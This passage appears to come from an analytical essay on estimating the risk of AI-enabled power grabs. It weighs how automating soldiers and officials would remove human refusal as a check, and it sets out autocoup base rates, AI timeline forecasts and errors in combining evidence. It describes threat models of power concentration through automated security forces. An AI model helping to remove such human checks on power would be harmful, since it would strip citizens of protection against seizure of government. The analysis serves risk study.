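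Whether strong institutions still help in a highly automated state depends largely on why leaders in strong democracies don't try to seize power today. Suppose b is 90%, and a weak democracy has a 10% chance of an attempt without automation and a 20% chance with it. Its total risk is 11%. If leaders in the strong democracy had held back only because they expected soldiers to refuse, automation might raise their chance of an attempt to 20% as well, making the total risk 10.8%. If they held back because parties and voters reject people who would try, the chance might stay at 1%, making the total risk about 0.5%. That is about a twentieth of the weak democracy's risk, even though an attempt would be just as likely to succeed in either country.

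Of the 83 autocoup attempts between 1945 and 2023 in Zhu's data, 30 took place in democracies, and 29 of those were in presidential systems. Zhu attributes this mainly to opportunity, since presidents usually command the armed forces, while a parliament can dismiss a prime minister at any time. If opportunity matters that much, an obedient force would probably lead to more attempts. But many presidential democracies are also young or poor, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of opportunity. The data also include only attempts to stay in office too long, and leaders might be more reluctant to use force than to overstay.

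### How fast will governments replace people?

The chance of automation depends on when AI can do the work and when governments let it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI does part of the research.

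Such forecasts can change within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. By November, AI was speeding up research by an amount that had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. This is a good reason to calculate a risk for several values of the automation chance instead of only one.

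Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, they say AI might find new drugs much sooner, but clinical trials would still take years. Two of them had set out this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that changed nearly everything but remained tools. The three also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Much of what soldiers and officials do in a crisis is open-ended.

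The two groups disagree less about the chance of automation than about AI in general, because neither is forecasting when armies will replace soldiers. AI that could do all white-collar work could replace analysts, lawyers and clerks, but holding a building or arresting a lawmaker would still take capable robots, which someone would have to manufacture and buy. This favours a slower estimate. But Kapoor and colleagues are writing about whole societies, and a power grab might need machines in only a few hundred jobs near the capital. An army could automate those jobs decades before hospitals and schools finished adapting.

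The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues identify include regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political resistance. Some of these are also weaker against a head of government than against a company, because a president can rewrite many of the executive's own rules and dismiss officials who move slowly. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic in about six months, which suggests that a determined department can change its software fairly quickly, though replacing one AI model with another is far easier than replacing soldiers.

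War would probably speed up automation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that military pressure makes speed, scale and autonomy seem more valuable, and that AI may replace people in ways that weaken oversight. It also says AI could strengthen institutions by helping people supervise the government, though it calls this more speculative. But an army that used AI mainly to check orders and keep records could become much more capable without raising the chance of automation.

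The automation chance also depends on how much of a power grab the estimate covers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces restrain a government even when it asks nothing of them, because they can stand aside while someone else overthrows it. A leader who had replaced enough soldiers to occupy parliament might still need thousands of others to protect him a month later. For the strong democracy in the table, one could consistently estimate an automation chance of 50% for the first night and 10% for the following year.

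Suppose both sides of this disagreement give an 80% chance that AI will be capable enough by the time of an attempt. If it is, one side thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will already have put it in the decisive jobs, and the other thinks the chance is 10%. The overall chance of automation is then 40% on the first view and 8% on the second. In the strong democracy without safeguards, an attempt would succeed 25% of the time on the first view and 7% on the second. In the weak democracy, the figures would be 36% and 23%. The speed of automation therefore matters more in the strong democracy, because its institutions provide more protection that automation could remove.

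Fast automation would also leave less time to build safeguards, so averaging the automation chance and s1 separately is a mistake. Suppose a strong democracy is equally likely to face fast automation, with an automation chance of 90% and an s1 of 60%, or slow automation, with an automation chance of 10% and an s1 of 20%. Applying the formula to each case and averaging the results gives a 29% chance of success. Applying it to the average automation chance (50%) and s1 (40%) gives only 21%.

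### Mistakes in combining evidence

A common mistake is to count the same weakness several times because several indices record it. V-Dem, EIU and Freedom House all lowered their ratings of the United States in 2025, partly because Congress did less to restrain the president. Based on Brownlee and Miao's data, the fall in V-Dem's score alone seemed to justify raising Treisman's estimate of the annual risk of breakdown from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 2,400. Making the same adjustment for each of the three ratings would double the original estimate, to 1 in 1,500, even though all three fell because of much the same events.

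Weaker oversight can still justify changing more than one part of the estimate. It might encourage a president to attempt a power grab, make the attempt more likely to succeed, and let the army buy AI without safeguards. These are separate effects, so a forecaster can raise t0, s0 and s1 without double counting, as long as each change has its own reason.

Lists of past power grabs overlap too. Zhu's list of 83 autocoups takes 50 from an earlier dataset that had merged eleven sources, and Goldsmith drew on eight datasets. If two such lists give similar results, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent searches.

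Another mistake is to treat checks as independent when one party or leader controls them. Suppose a country has four checks on a power grab (a legislature, a high court, the army's leadership and the state governments) and each has a 50% chance of stopping one. If they are independent, all four fail about 6% of the time. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the leader's allies control all four, and that each check then has only a 10% chance of stopping him. Each check's overall chance is still 50% if it has a 77% chance when his allies are not in control. If the checks are otherwise independent, all four now fail about 26% of the time.

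Zhu cites this kind of influence over courts, legislatures and security services as one reason autocoups succeed so often. This influence also means that the number of checks listed in a constitution is a poor guide to safety. The new Congress will make American checks more independent of the president from January 2027, but an estimate that extends into the 2030s has to allow for one party controlling both Congress and the presidency again.

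Forecasters can also go wrong by using the base rate of one outcome to predict another. The 83 autocoup attempts Zhu records occurred in about 9,400 country-years, a rate of roughly 0.9% per country per year. That is 26 times Treisman's estimate of the annual risk that American democracy breaks down. The two figures don't conflict, because Zhu's covers attempts in every kind of regime, while Treisman's covers completed breakdowns in one rich democracy.

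The 77% success rate is just as easy to misuse. In 47 of the 83 cases, leaders tried to allow their own re-election or remove term limits, often through a legislature or a court. All ten attempts to remove term limits succeeded, but leaders who refused to accept an election defeat usually failed. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a president sent troops or robots into parliament.

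A successful seizure of power may not last. Zhu finds that democracy scores fall sharply after ordinary coups but typically recover within two years, while after autocoups they stay down for at least that long. The risk of permanent rule is therefore the chance of a successful seizure multiplied by the chance that the new ruler then stays in control. For a leader with an automated army, that second chance is probably higher than the historical record suggests.

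Estimates of extreme power concentration worldwide also have to combine several routes. 80,000 Hours worries about three: seizing institutions, becoming far richer than everyone else, and controlling what people know. Each makes the others easier; for example, a captured government can enrich its rulers and manage the news. Adding the probabilities of the three routes would overstate the total risk, because some futures involve more than one. Multiplying them as if the routes were unrelated would greatly underestimate the chance of all three happening together.
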